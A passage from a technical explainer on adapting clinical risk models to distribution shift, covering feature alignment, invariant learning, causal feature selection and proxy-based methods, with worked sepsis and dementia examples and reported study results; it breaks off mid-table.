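These explanations imply the same average but different variances. An offset would leave the overall variance at 1.48, whereas the higher sepsis rate would raise it to 1.77. This reasoning assumes that any offset is the same for everyone. If each outcome group can have its own offset, the explanations can again be indistinguishable. With normal distributions, a target population in which 26% of patients are septic has the same overall lactate distribution as one in which 74% are septic and the two groups have swapped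 lactate levels. A doctor would immediately dismiss the second possibility, but the unlabelled data do not rule it out.

### Aligning feature distributions

With hundreds of features, or with images, nobody can write a conversion for each measurement. Alignment methods train a neural network to compute new features Z from the original ones, together with a model that predicts the outcome from Z. Training minimises

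prediction loss on source patients + λ × distance between P(Z) and Q(Z)

where λ determines how strongly the method enforces alignment. The calculation uses the target patients' features but not their outcomes. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes two common distances, and a third approach replaces the distance with a competition between networks:

- Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares covariance matrices, which record how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. Some versions also compare the means.
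- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of a large family of functions of the features. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to tell source patients from target patients. The first network learns features that make this as difficult as possible.

The second network performs the same task as the classifier that estimates importance weights. Weighting uses the classifier's predictions to set each patient's weight, whereas adversarial training changes the features until the second network fails at the task.

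*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that detailed records contain much information that identifies the hospital but is irrelevant to the outcome, and that removing it can bring the two populations closer together. It also warns that the learned features may predict the outcome better in the source population than in the target, and that success often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

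An error bound shows what the main assumption is. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that

target error ≤ source error + distance between feature distributions + difference in labelling

The last term measures the difference between P(Y|Z) and Q(Y|Z), averaged over source or target patients, whichever average is smaller. Alignment reduces the first two terms, but training cannot control the last because it depends on target outcomes. It is zero only if patients with the same Z have the same risk in both populations, which is the covariate shift assumption applied to the learned features. By Tasche's theorem on reduced features, that assumption can fail for Z even when it holds for X.

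The same paper gives an example in which alignment makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Source cases are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target cases are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A rule that labels only values between −0.5 and 1.5 positive classifies every case in both populations correctly. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both populations evenly between 0 and 1, so they match. But the positives are now in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so a model that classifies every source case correctly is wrong about every target case.

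#### When prevalence changes

In that example, half of the cases are positive in both populations. A change in prevalence can make alignment fail even without such an awkward transformation. Suppose that in the lactate example the device is unchanged but sepsis has risen from 14% to 26%. The average reading rises from 2.28 to 2.52, so matching the means subtracts 0.24 from every target reading, even though every reading was correct.

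The correction then moves predictions in the wrong direction. With the normal distributions assumed above, a lactate of 3 is equally common among septic and non-septic patients, so the risk at that value equals the overall sepsis rate, which was 14% in the source and is 26% in the target. After alignment, the model receives 2.76 instead of 3 and predicts 9.2%.

More thorough alignment would not help, because if the features have the same distribution in both periods, so do the predictions made from them. A model calibrated in the source period would keep predicting an average risk of 14%, however common sepsis became.

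Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general limit. When alignment is perfect,

source error + target error ≥ ½ d(P(Y), Q(Y))²

where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For sepsis rates of 14% and 26%, the limit is only 0.8 percentage points. A simpler argument gives a much higher one. With aligned features, a yes/no classifier labels the same share of patients positive in both periods. That share cannot equal both 14% and 26%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 12 percentage points. Using separate transformations for source and target, as some methods do, does not remove the limit.

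Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial training on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even as accuracy on the source kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit appears in the collections. They could tell when to stop training because they had the target labels, which a hospital still waiting for outcomes would not have.

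The usual repair is to correct for prevalence and align at the same time. Li, Murias and colleagues estimate the target's outcome proportions while learning the aligned features (*On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) assumes that P(Z|Y), rather than P(Z), is the same in source and target. If the lactate hospital weighted its source patients to a sepsis rate of 26%, their average reading would be 2.52, leaving no difference to subtract. But the hospital has to estimate that rate from features that may have changed, so it must again decide whether a device fault or a real rise in sepsis explains the readings.

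### Finding one predictor for all training environments

Developers who have outcomes from several hospitals or periods can look for a relationship that has already stayed the same across them. They need no target data at this stage. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns features φ(X) and a predictor f by solving

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f∘φ), where f must be the best predictor from φ(X) in every environment e

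Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition, so it uses any feature that helps on average. The condition excludes features whose relationship with the outcome varies between environments. Software usually replaces the condition with a penalty because it is hard to enforce exactly.

Suppose one source hospital uses the old lactate assay and another uses the new one, and 14% of patients are septic at both. The best risk predictions for patients with and without the flag are 32.9% and 6.7% at the first hospital, and 20.9% and 8.6% at the second. No single pair of predictions is best at both, so the method discards the flag and predicts 14% for everyone. If every training hospital had used the old assay, the method would have kept the flag, and its predictions would have been wrong at a hospital using the new one. The method therefore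 assumes that P(Y|φ(X)) is the same in the target as in the training environments, and that the training environments differ from one another in the ways the target will differ from them.

Two related methods use the loss in each environment instead of searching for invariant features. As Reddy and colleagues describe them, variance risk extrapolation adds a penalty when the average loss differs between environments, and group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss in the worst one. However, the loss can differ between environments even when the relationship is the same. In the covariate shift version of the lactate example, the model's predicted risks were correct in both periods, but its mean squared error rose from 0.107 to 0.132, and a penalty on that difference would count against the model.

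Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, statistically tests whether the outcome depends on each subset of the features in the same way in every environment. It keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes. The reasoning is that the direct causes of an outcome should predict it in the same way wherever the process that produces it is unchanged. A new definition of sepsis would break the assumption that this process is unchanged, because it changes the outcome directly.

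The procedure is cautious because it returns only features that belong to every passing subset. In the two-hospital example, the sepsis rate is 14% at both hospitals, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no features. Lactate may still be related to sepsis, but the data from these two hospitals do not prove a stable relationship.

### Dropping features with the help of a causal graph

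Developers can also decide which features to trust before they have data from other sites. Butler and colleagues draw on earlier work by Subbaswamy and Saria that does this using causal knowledge. The developers draw a causal graph of the features, the outcome and any important unobserved causes. They add a node S for whatever differs between sites, with an arrow to each variable that S affects directly. A set of features is safe if, once their values are known, S gives no further information about the outcome. If the graph is right, the risk given those features is the same at every site.

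In the donepezil example, developers can predict severe dementia from the prescription and the level of p-tau217, a biomarker of Alzheimer's disease. Neurodegeneration, which is unobserved, influences the biomarker, the prescription and the later severity of dementia. Prescribing policy differs between clinics and affects only the prescription.

The policy alone gives no information about later severity, but it becomes informative once the model includes the prescription, because a prescription implies more advanced disease at a clinic that prescribes late than at one that prescribes early. The risk given both biomarker and prescription therefore differs between clinics. The risk given the biomarker alone is the same across clinics, so Butler and colleagues choose the model that uses only the biomarker.

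They accept that donepezil may sometimes be worth keeping, because it improves predictions at the original clinic and the loss elsewhere may be small if prescribing policies are similar. They therefore suggest stress-testing the model against different policies. They also mention reweighting if data from the new clinic are available. Ordinary covariate shift weights would not be enough, because the risk for a given biomarker level and prescription has changed. The developers would need to know how prescriptions relate to disease stage at the new clinic, not just how many there are.

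The choice of the biomarker assumes that the developers were right to leave certain arrows out of their causal graph. If donepezil itself delayed severe symptoms, prescribing policy would affect the outcome, and P(Y|biomarker) would differ between clinics too. A new p-tau217 assay would have the same effect. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong.

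A feature can also be unstable because of which patients are included in the data. In another of their examples, a hospital with strict admission rules develops a model to predict readmission with heart failure. Severe asthma and heart failure are unrelated in the general population, but each can lead to admission. Patients admitted without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, since something else must explain their admission. The model therefore associates asthma with a lower risk of readmission, which would be misleading at a hospital with looser rules. The developers can drop asthma from the model or weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, which requires data on people who were not admitted.

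Sometimes developers can remove the unstable part of a feature and keep the rest. Dermatologists draw marks on the skin near suspicious lesions, and their marking habits differ. A melanoma model trained on photographs of these lesions may learn to associate the marks with cancer. Software can paint over the marks before training while preserving the lesion's appearance. Developers then have to test whether the edited images retain enough information for an accurate diagnosis.

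### Results on patient records

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison on hospital records, found little benefit from alignment or invariant learning. It used intensive care admissions from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis within a week, and invasive ventilation within a day. Performance did fall over time, with a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data losing 0.090 in AUROC by 2017–2019.

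The researchers then trained models on data from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on data from 2017 to 2019. They tried CORAL, maximum mean discrepancy, adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation. For the first three, which are alignment methods, they also ran versions that used the features of 100 to 1,500 patients from the target years. Compared with ordinary training, AUROC changed by −0.003 to 0.050. Some models did significantly better and others significantly worse, with no consistent gain.

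Guo and colleagues restated their sepsis results for a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model with ordinary training missed 3 of the 11 and gave 29 false alarms. The model trained adversarially with 1,500 target patients also missed 3 and gave 28 false alarms.

Newer data were more useful. Extending ordinary training from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, depending on the task, and a model trained on 2017–2019 itself did better still, by up to 0.071. Tuning usually selected weak alignment or invariance penalties, and stronger ones did not help. A change in prevalence may be part of the reason, since the share of long stays rose from 29.8% in the first period to 35.2% in the last, but the study did not investigate the cause.

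Pretraining gave better results the following year. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, trained neural networks on Stanford patients' records to predict the next day's medical codes, then froze the networks and used their output as features for logistic regression. The premise is that a summary of the whole record may have a steadier relationship with the outcome than individual codes do. The method does not force any distribution to match.

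Where performance declined over time, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for logistic regression on simple indicators of recorded events. For admission to intensive care, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%, but for readmission within 30 days the pretrained model's AUROC fell more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse. As the pretraining data grew, transformers improved more at ranking patients than gated recurrent units, the other network design tested. But the larger datasets also included more recent years, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

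In 2025, Reddy and colleagues compared invariant learning with ordinary training on the eight TableShift datasets, three of which concern health. They also compared models that used every feature with models that used only a conservative list of causes of the outcome. XGBoost, which appears in the table below, combines many small decision trees.

| Average accuracy | All features, training environments | All features, new environments | Causal features only, new environments |
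|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 85.2% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 83.6% | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 78.4% | 72.3% | 69.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.2% | 64.9% | 61.2% |
| Variance risk extrapolation | 59.7% | 63.1% | 56.6% |

Ordinary training did best, and every method lost accuracy when restricted to the causal features. These results are averages over five random settings of each method, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. Most of the loss came from an overly strict list of causes. With a broader list that included arguable causes, XGBoost reached 76.7% and the ordinary neural network 73.8%, and adding all the remaining features changed these figures only to 77.0% and 73.3%.

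More favourable results have appeared since. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, predicted readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals. They trained on one racial group at a time and tested on the others. Their method, which combines invariant learning with artificially generated patients, improved AUROC by about 2 percentage points on average over the methods they compared it with. This gain comes from the two techniques together, and it applies to differences between groups of patients, not changes over time. Each model learned from only one real group, so it could only learn relationships that held across real and generated patients of that group, and the generated patients may not have varied in the ways the other groups did.

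### Invariant features under hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues argue that invariance cannot be enough when an unobserved variable influences both features and outcome. In the example of the lactate hospital with two types of admission, no predictor based on the recorded data is right in both periods. The flag's relationship with sepsis is unstable, since the risk given the flag is 32.9% in the source and 44.5% in the target. Dropping the flag does not help, because the overall sepsis rate also rises from 14% to 26%.

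They express the argument in terms of information. Let Ŷ be the prediction and E the environment. Under hidden confounding, they conclude that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The left side is the information the predictions carry about the outcome. The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part of the features' information that is missing from the predictions. On this view, a model should learn how features and outcome are related in each environment, rather than keep only what all environments share.

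The equation holds exactly only if several terms that measure the shifts cancel, and in the lactate example they don't. With both periods weighted equally, the flag carries an average of 0.089 bits of information about sepsis within each period but 0.098 bits in the pooled data. Reddy and colleagues also report that the right side of the equation rises with accuracy across methods, but this is weak support for the equation, since almost any measure of how informative the predictions are would do the same. One fixed predictor cannot match two different relationships, whether or not the equation holds.

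Butler and colleagues argue for stable features because a model built on stable relationships provides a baseline for performance after deployment. Unstable features may well be useful at a new site, but nobody can verify this in advance. The table compares the two policies in the lactate example by the mean squared error of the predicted risks. Without the flag, the model predicts 14% for everyone.

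| | New assay, 14% septic | More type 1 admissions, 26% septic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the flag | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| Model without the flag | 0.120 | 0.207 |
| Model with the flag, refitted to target outcomes | 0.117 | 0.165 |

With the new assay, dropping the flag gives a slightly lower error than trusting the old relationship, but when admissions change, it gives a much larger one. The flag's relationship with sepsis has changed in both cases, but after the change in admissions the flag still helps identify the sicker patients, and a prediction of 14% for everyone is badly out of date. The flag rate is 44% in both cases, so the hospital cannot use it to decide whether to drop the flag.

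The baseline is therefore dependable only if some useful relationship is stable. The biomarker may provide one for the dementia developers, if prescribing policy is the only relevant difference between clinics. They could deploy the biomarker model first and add donepezil once local outcomes show how prescriptions relate to severity there. The lactate hospital has no such feature, so to do better before outcomes arrive, it needs a recorded variable that carries information about admission type.

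## Using proxies for the unobserved domain

If the lactate hospital cannot see admission type in the new data, it may still be able to estimate how common each type has become. This is easiest when the source data record the type, perhaps because a research team read the patients' charts. Similarly, developers may have collected a sensitive demographic category for training that nobody collects at the bedside. When neither the source data nor the new data record the type, the hospital needs a proxy, such as the patient's home region, and several further assumptions.

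### When only the source data record the domain

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write the target risk as an average over types and replace the target quantities one by one:

q(Y|x) = Σᵤ q(Y|x,u) q(u|x)

= Σᵤ p(Y|x,u) p(x|u) q(u) / q(x)

= Σᵤ p(Y|x,u) p(u|x) [q(u)/p(u)] [p(x)/q(x)]

The second line uses Bayes' rule and the latent shift assumption. The third line applies Bayes' rule again, this time in the source. The last factor is the same for every outcome, so the hospital can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

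q(Y|x) ∝ Σᵤ p(Y|x,u) p(u|x) q(u)/p(u)

The source data supply everything except q(u), the new share of each type. To find it, the hospital can use the confusion matrix method for label shift, with admission type in place of the outcome and the flag in place of the classifier's prediction. The flag is present in 20% of type 0 patients and 60% of type 1 patients, so a target flag rate of 44% means that

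0.44 = 0.2(1 − q) + 0.6q

and q, the share of type 1, is 60%. This gives the same weights as before, 0.5 for type 0 patients and 3 for type 1 patients. Of the flagged source patients, 57.1% are type 0 and 42.9% are type 1. The sum for sepsis is 20% × 0.571 × 0.5 + 50% × 0.429 × 3 = 0.700, and the sum for no sepsis is 0.871. The risk is 0.700/1.571, or 44.5%, which is the true figure. The same calculation gives the correct 11.4% for patients without the flag.

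The estimated share is less certain than the risk that depends on it. With 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, the 95% interval for the share of type 1 is about 45% to 75%, but the risk for a flagged patient changes only from 41% to 47% over that range. A single yes/no flag would not be enough to estimate the shares of three types, just as it is not enough for three outcome classes.

Nobody has to refit the model when the population changes again. The hospital only needs to re-estimate q(u).

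### When a simpler correction would do

The error formulas given earlier apply if the hospital corrects for covariate shift or label shift when the real change is in U. The errors for different types can still add up to zero after such a change, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the formulas that neither correction can have zero error unless nothing has shifted.

The first two causal graphs described earlier are examples. The covariate shift correction is exact when P(Y|x,u) does not depend on u, and the label shift correction is exact when U affects the features only through the outcome. The paper's causal graph excludes these two cases by assumption, but changes in the mix of patient types can still cancel out by chance. Suppose flagged patients are divided equally among three types, with risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. If the middle type grows to 60% of flagged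 patients and the others shrink to 20% each, the average risk is still 30%. The paper's simulation section mentions another exception, which is that P(Y|X) does not change if the features reveal each patient's type.

With two types of patient, the error of the covariate shift correction is the difference in risk between the types multiplied by the change in their shares among patients with the same features. For flagged patients in the lactate example, this is 30 points × 39% = 11.7 points, the error found earlier. If the types' risks differed by only 3 points, the error would be about 1.2 points, and the noise added by a proxy method might well exceed the error it removed.

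### Recovering the types from a proxy and a concept

Suppose nobody recorded admission type in either period. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, building on a 2014 result by Kuroki and Pearl, show that the hospital can still find q(Y|x) if the source data contain two extra variables, a proxy W, which depends only on U, and a concept C, which is a higher-level finding. Within each admission type, the features must affect the outcome only through C. Their example of C is a physician's summary of the presence and spread of infection. The target data need only contain X.

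Adding two variables to the lactate example shows how this works. The proxy is home region, and 25% of type 0 patients and 75% of type 1 patients live outside the city. The concept is a note of suspected infection. Among patients with such a note, the risk of sepsis is 32% in type 0 and 60% in type 1, with or without the flag. The hospital doesn't know these four percentages and has only the counts below, scaled up to 100,000 source patients to avoid fractions.

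| Patients with suspected infection | Septic, outside the city | All, outside the city | Septic, in the city | All, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the flag | 5,088 | 9,600 | 3,744 | 9,600 |
| Without the flag | 1,232 | 2,800 | 1,776 | 5,200 |

1. *Find how the proxy relates to each type.* Choose a percentage and subtract that share of all patients from the septic patients in each cell. At 32%, the type 0 patients cancel out exactly, because 32% of them are septic. This leaves 2,016 outside the city and 672 inside it for flagged patients, and 336 and 112 for the others. The ratio is 3 to 1 in both rows. Region is unrelated to the flag within a type, so equal ratios are the sign that only one type is left, and 75% of that type must live outside the city. The only other percentage that produces equal ratios is 60%, which removes type 1 and shows that 25% of type 0 live outside the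 city. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues find these percentages as the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same counts.
2. *Find the mix of types for each feature value.* Of all flagged source patients, 46.4% live outside the city. That is 42.9% of the way from 25% to 75%, so 42.9% of them are type 1. For unflagged patients the figures are 30.6% and 11.1%.
3. *Find the new shares of the types.* The previous step gives the flag rate within each type, so the target's flag rate of 44% again implies that 60% of target patients are type 1.
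4. *Find the risk within each type.* Of the flagged septic patients, 57.6% live outside the city, so 65.2% are type 1. In the original 1,000 source patients, this makes 60 of the 92 flagged septic patients, out of 120 flagged patients of type 1. Their risk is 50%. For type 0 it is 32 in 160, or 20%.
5. *Apply the adjustment formula*, which gives 44.5% as before.

The hospital never learns which of the two recovered types is the trauma admissions, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula sums over both types.

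Each step relies on a condition:

- U has a limited number of types, and X and W each have at least as many values as there are types.
- The types differ enough in their features, their proxy values and their risk given the concept. Mathematically, the matrices in the calculation must have full rank and the eigenvalues must differ.
- Every type in the target also occurs in the source.
- Within a type, the proxy is unrelated to the features, the concept and the outcome.
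- Within a type, the features say nothing more about the outcome once the concept is known.

The last condition explains why a proxy alone is not enough here. Without the note, type 0 patients have a 20% risk with the flag and a 5% risk without it, so no single percentage could be used to remove them from both rows. The condition is also hard to believe for sepsis. A doctor may write "suspected infection" before the lactate result arrives, and the result would then add information that is not in the note. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are typically untestable because U is unobserved.

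They tested the method only on simulated data. Type 1 made up 10% of a source dataset of 10,000 cases and up to 90% of the target. With discrete features and the largest shift, the root mean squared error of the predicted risks fell from 0.194 without adaptation to 0.056. For continuous features, they used a neural network that encodes the same causal structure, with these results for the largest shift:

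| Method | AUROC in the target |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 |
| Covariate shift weights | 0.327 |
| Label shift weights, true outcome rates supplied | 0.685 |
| Proxy and concept, with the causal structure | 0.813 |
| Same network without the causal structure | 0.673 |
| Adjustment formula with U known in the source | 0.917 |
| Model trained on target outcomes | 0.919 |

The adjustment formula loses almost no performance when U is known. Recovering U is most of the difficulty, even though these proxies were good. According to the simulation's equations, the noisiest proxy matched the true type 84% of the time, and the other two matched it 98% and 99.9% of the time. With the noisiest proxy, the continuous version of the eigenvalue method did worse than no adaptation.

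### Bridge functions

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering the types at all. They look for a function m(w,x), called a bridge function, whose average over the proxy equals the risk in every type:

Σ_w m(w,x) p(w|u) = P(Y=1|x,u) for every u

Within each type, the proxy's distribution and the risk are the same in both periods. The equality therefore holds for any mix of types, and

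q(Y=1|x) = Σ_w m(w,x) q(w|x)

The hospital can measure q(w|x) if it records the proxy for target patients. It can learn m from several source hospitals with different mixes of types.

With a yes/no proxy, the bridge is a straight line. In the source hospital, 46.4% of flagged patients live outside the city and 32.9% have sepsis. Suppose that at a second hospital half of the patients are type 1. There, 62.5% of flagged patients live outside the city and 42.5% have sepsis. On the line through these two hospitals' values, sepsis risk rises by 6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share living outside the city. In the target period, 65.9% of flagged patients live outside the city, and the line gives the correct risk, 44.5%.

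Only the averages of the bridge values are meaningful. For flagged patients, the bridge values are 65% for those from outside the city and 5% for those from inside it, while the actual risks of these groups in the source are 40.8% and 26.0%. For unflagged patients, one of the bridge values is negative (−2.5%), which no risk can be.

Data from one source hospital cannot determine the line, because many lines pass through a single point. One of these lines uses the ordinary risks of 40.8% and 26.0%, which the hospital would get by adding region to its model as a feature. In the target, that line gives 35.7%, which is much too low. The risk for a given flag and region also depends on the mix of types, so it changes when the mix does.

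The source hospitals must also differ enough. If only 25% of the second hospital's patients were type 1, the two hospitals' flagged patients would differ by 3.6 points in region share and 2.1 points in risk, and sampling error could easily make the estimated slope unreliable. In general, Tsai and colleagues require the number of source domains and the number of proxy values each to be at least the number of types.

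A concept can replace the extra hospitals. Among source patients with suspected infection, half of those with the flag are type 1, compared with a fifth of those without it. Within each type, the flag makes no further difference to these patients' risk, so the two groups can be used in place of two hospitals. The target data must then include both the concept and the proxy.

#### Continuous domains

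If U is continuous, such as income or severity of illness, no finite number of source domains guarantees the right answer. Each domain gives one average over U, and a curve can match the average in every source domain and still have the wrong shape.

Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which U lies between −π and π and has density (1 + cos(ru))/2π in source domain r. Suppose there are k source domains, and a candidate bridge is wrong by cos((k+1)u) at each value of u. The errors average to zero in all k domains, so the bridge fits the source data perfectly. In domain k + 1, they average to 0.5.

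Such an error must oscillate faster as k grows, so more domains should reduce the possible error if the true relationship is smooth. Tsai and colleagues leave the rate of this reduction to future work. In one of their simulations with a continuous U, two source domains were enough for effective adaptation, but this was an easy case because the proxy followed U almost exactly and the outcome was linear in U. The version with concepts does allow a continuous U, provided the features vary enough with it.

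#### Experiments

For the version with several domains, Tsai and colleagues simulated three source domains with 3,200 training cases each and a target with 9,600. The table gives the target AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

| Share of type 0 in the sources | Share of type 0 in the target | Ordinary training on pooled sources | Bridge function | Bridge function fitted to target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
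| 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge function also beat the alignment and invariant learning methods in all three tasks, but in the last one the gain was small.

Their only clinical experiment used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the imaging counterpart of the Boston MIMIC databases. The task was to identify images with no abnormal finding. The researchers resampled patients so that the outcome depended on sex. In the source, 10% of the women's images and 90% of the men's had no abnormal finding, and in the most extreme target these figures were reversed. They used the radiologist's report as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy.

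Adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on target data when it used the concept. With two source domains and no concept, it did no better than the same estimator using only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar for such small samples.

Neither result is strong evidence about hospital use. The outcome labels were extracted from the radiology reports, so a hospital that had the target patients' reports could have extracted their outcomes directly. Age was also a doubtful proxy. The hidden variable in this design is which of two groups a patient belongs to. One group contains women without findings and men with findings, and the other contains women with findings and men without. If findings become more common with age equally in both sexes, each group contains both younger and older patients, and age hardly separates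 the groups.

#### When the proxy cannot tell some types apart

Suppose the hospital also admits nursing home patients, and 75% of them live outside the city, the same share as for type 1. Region then cannot distinguish these two types. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) treats types with the same proxy distribution as one class and shows that the target prediction can still have a unique answer if the source domains mix these classes in different enough proportions.

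This relaxes the requirement on the proxy but relies heavily on another condition, which cannot be tested directly. Variation in U that matters for the outcome must appear as a difference between classes. If nursing home patients had a lower risk than type 1 patients and became more common within their shared class, the risk would fall while the region figures stayed the same. The paper's experiments use synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

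#### Predictions and treatment effects

Proxy methods come from research on treatment effects, and a hospital should not confuse that use with adapting a predictive model. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of X on Y in a new domain where only the proxy is observed. The method needs sufficiently diverse source domains, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that the effect is generally not uniquely determined without them.

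Suppose X in the lactate example were a treatment instead of a flag, with the same figures. Giving it to every target patient would give an outcome rate of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%, or 38%. A risk model should predict 44.5%, the rate among patients who receive the treatment in practice, which is higher because more of them are type 1.

### A method with one extra variable

Prashant and colleagues need only a proxy in the source data, with no concept and no second labelled hospital. Their method has three stages:

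1. A neural network predicts the proxy from the features, but it must do so by first assigning each patient a probability of belonging to each type. The developers increase the number of types until the predictions stop improving.
2. A second model learns a separate outcome prediction for each type and averages them using those probabilities.
3. After deployment, the hospital estimates the new shares of the types from the target patients' features and reweights the average.

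Training therefore needs no target data, though the final adjustment does. Another version uses the source hospital's identity instead of the proxy and needs outcomes from only one of the hospitals.

The method assumes that, for each type, patients with some combination of features almost certainly belong to it. This helps because the proxy's behavior in a type can be observed directly in a group made up only of that type. If, for every type, such patients belong to it with probability at least η, the error in the estimated type probabilities is at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This bound is zero when η = 1 and grows without limit as η approaches ½.

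The lactate flag fails this test because even among flagged patients, only 42.9% are type 1. If the hospital still assumed that all flagged patients were one type and all unflagged patients the other, the "types" would just be the flag's two values. The predicted risk would stay at 32.9%, the same as under the covariate shift assumption.

Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, as long as each new feature adds information about the type. This is reasonable for images or detailed records. But if the features identified nearly every patient's type, the method would be unnecessary, because an ordinary flexible model could already account for type.

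On simulated data with three types, the method classified 89.6% of target cases correctly, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training. Prashant and colleagues also used US census data, with these accuracies in the target:

| Outcome | Hidden variable | Source of information about it | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, independent living | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
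| Public health insurance | Age | Artificial proxy, 80% correct | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Artificial proxy, 95% correct | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Three source datasets | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | Three source datasets | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

None of the data were clinical, and only the employment task used real proxies. On that task, the gain over the best competitor was 0.7 points. The shift was also extreme, since disabled people made up 5% of the source and 95% of the target. The comparison with Tsai and colleagues' method was uneven because it needs both a proxy and several sources, and the researchers replaced whichever was missing with random noise.

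The methods differ in what a hospital has to record:

| Method | Source data | Target data | Types of U allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Features, outcome, proxy, concept | Features | Discrete |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Features, outcome, proxy, concept | Features, proxy, concept | Discrete or continuous |
| Tsai and colleagues, several sources | Features, outcome and proxy from each | Features, proxy | Discrete |
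| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | Features, outcome, proxy | Features, after training | Discrete |

### Would region or insurance work as a proxy?

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest home region as a proxy for income, and Prashant and colleagues use public insurance as a proxy for disability. Hospitals routinely record both, but neither paper tests its proxy on patients.

To be useful, a proxy must be strongly related to the hidden variable. Region is in the lactate example, because the trauma unit draws patients from far away. An error of 1 percentage point in a region's share there becomes an error of 2 points in the share of type 1. If 45% of type 0 patients and 55% of type 1 patients lived outside the city, the same error would become 10 points.

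The proxy must also be unrelated to the features within each type. Region is more likely to fail this condition than the others, because patients from outside the city travel further and may arrive later, with higher lactate than city patients of the same type. Insurance can also fail it if it influences which tests staff order. The hospital could add travel time to its definition of U, but two admission types and two travel times make four types, and a yes/no region variable cannot distinguish all four.

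Some methods have less of a problem with a proxy that directly affects the outcome, as insurance might by changing access to treatment. Prashant and colleagues point out that Tsai and colleagues' method allows this, whereas their own does not. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method does not allow it either.

Finally, a method that uses the proxy in both periods requires the proxy to relate to the unobserved domain in the same way in both. Suppose a rural emergency department closes, and the share of type 0 patients who live outside the city rises from 25% to 40%, while the mix of admission types stays the same. Among flagged patients, the share who live outside the city rises from 46.4% to 55%, and the bridge function predicts a risk of 38% when the true risk is still 32.9%. Expanding eligibility for public insurance would cause the same kind of error, since people would change insurance category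 without becoming sicker.

Methods that use the proxy only in the source avoid this problem, but they depend entirely on the target features. If the new lactate assay described earlier had raised the flag rate to 44%, they would still estimate that type 1 had grown to 60% of admissions. They would predict a 44.5% risk for flagged patients, whose true risk would be 20.9%. Recording region in the target as well would reveal the mistake. If 60% of patients were type 1, 55% of all patients would live outside the city, but the figure would stay at 35% if only the assay had changed.

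The hospital could also reduce its dependence on the proxy by reading the charts of a random sample of source patients and recording their admission type. It could then use the adjustment formula directly, without a concept or a second hospital.

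## What can be learned before outcomes from the target period arrive

Suppose the lactate hospital knows its source patients' flags and outcomes, but knows only that 44% of patients in the target period have the flag. The earlier sections give four different conclusions from that rate, each based on its own assumption. The last column of the table adds the number of patients per 1,000 the hospital would treat if it treated everyone with a risk above 25%.

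| Assumed cause of the higher flag rate | Sepsis rate | Risk with the flag | Risk without the flag | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
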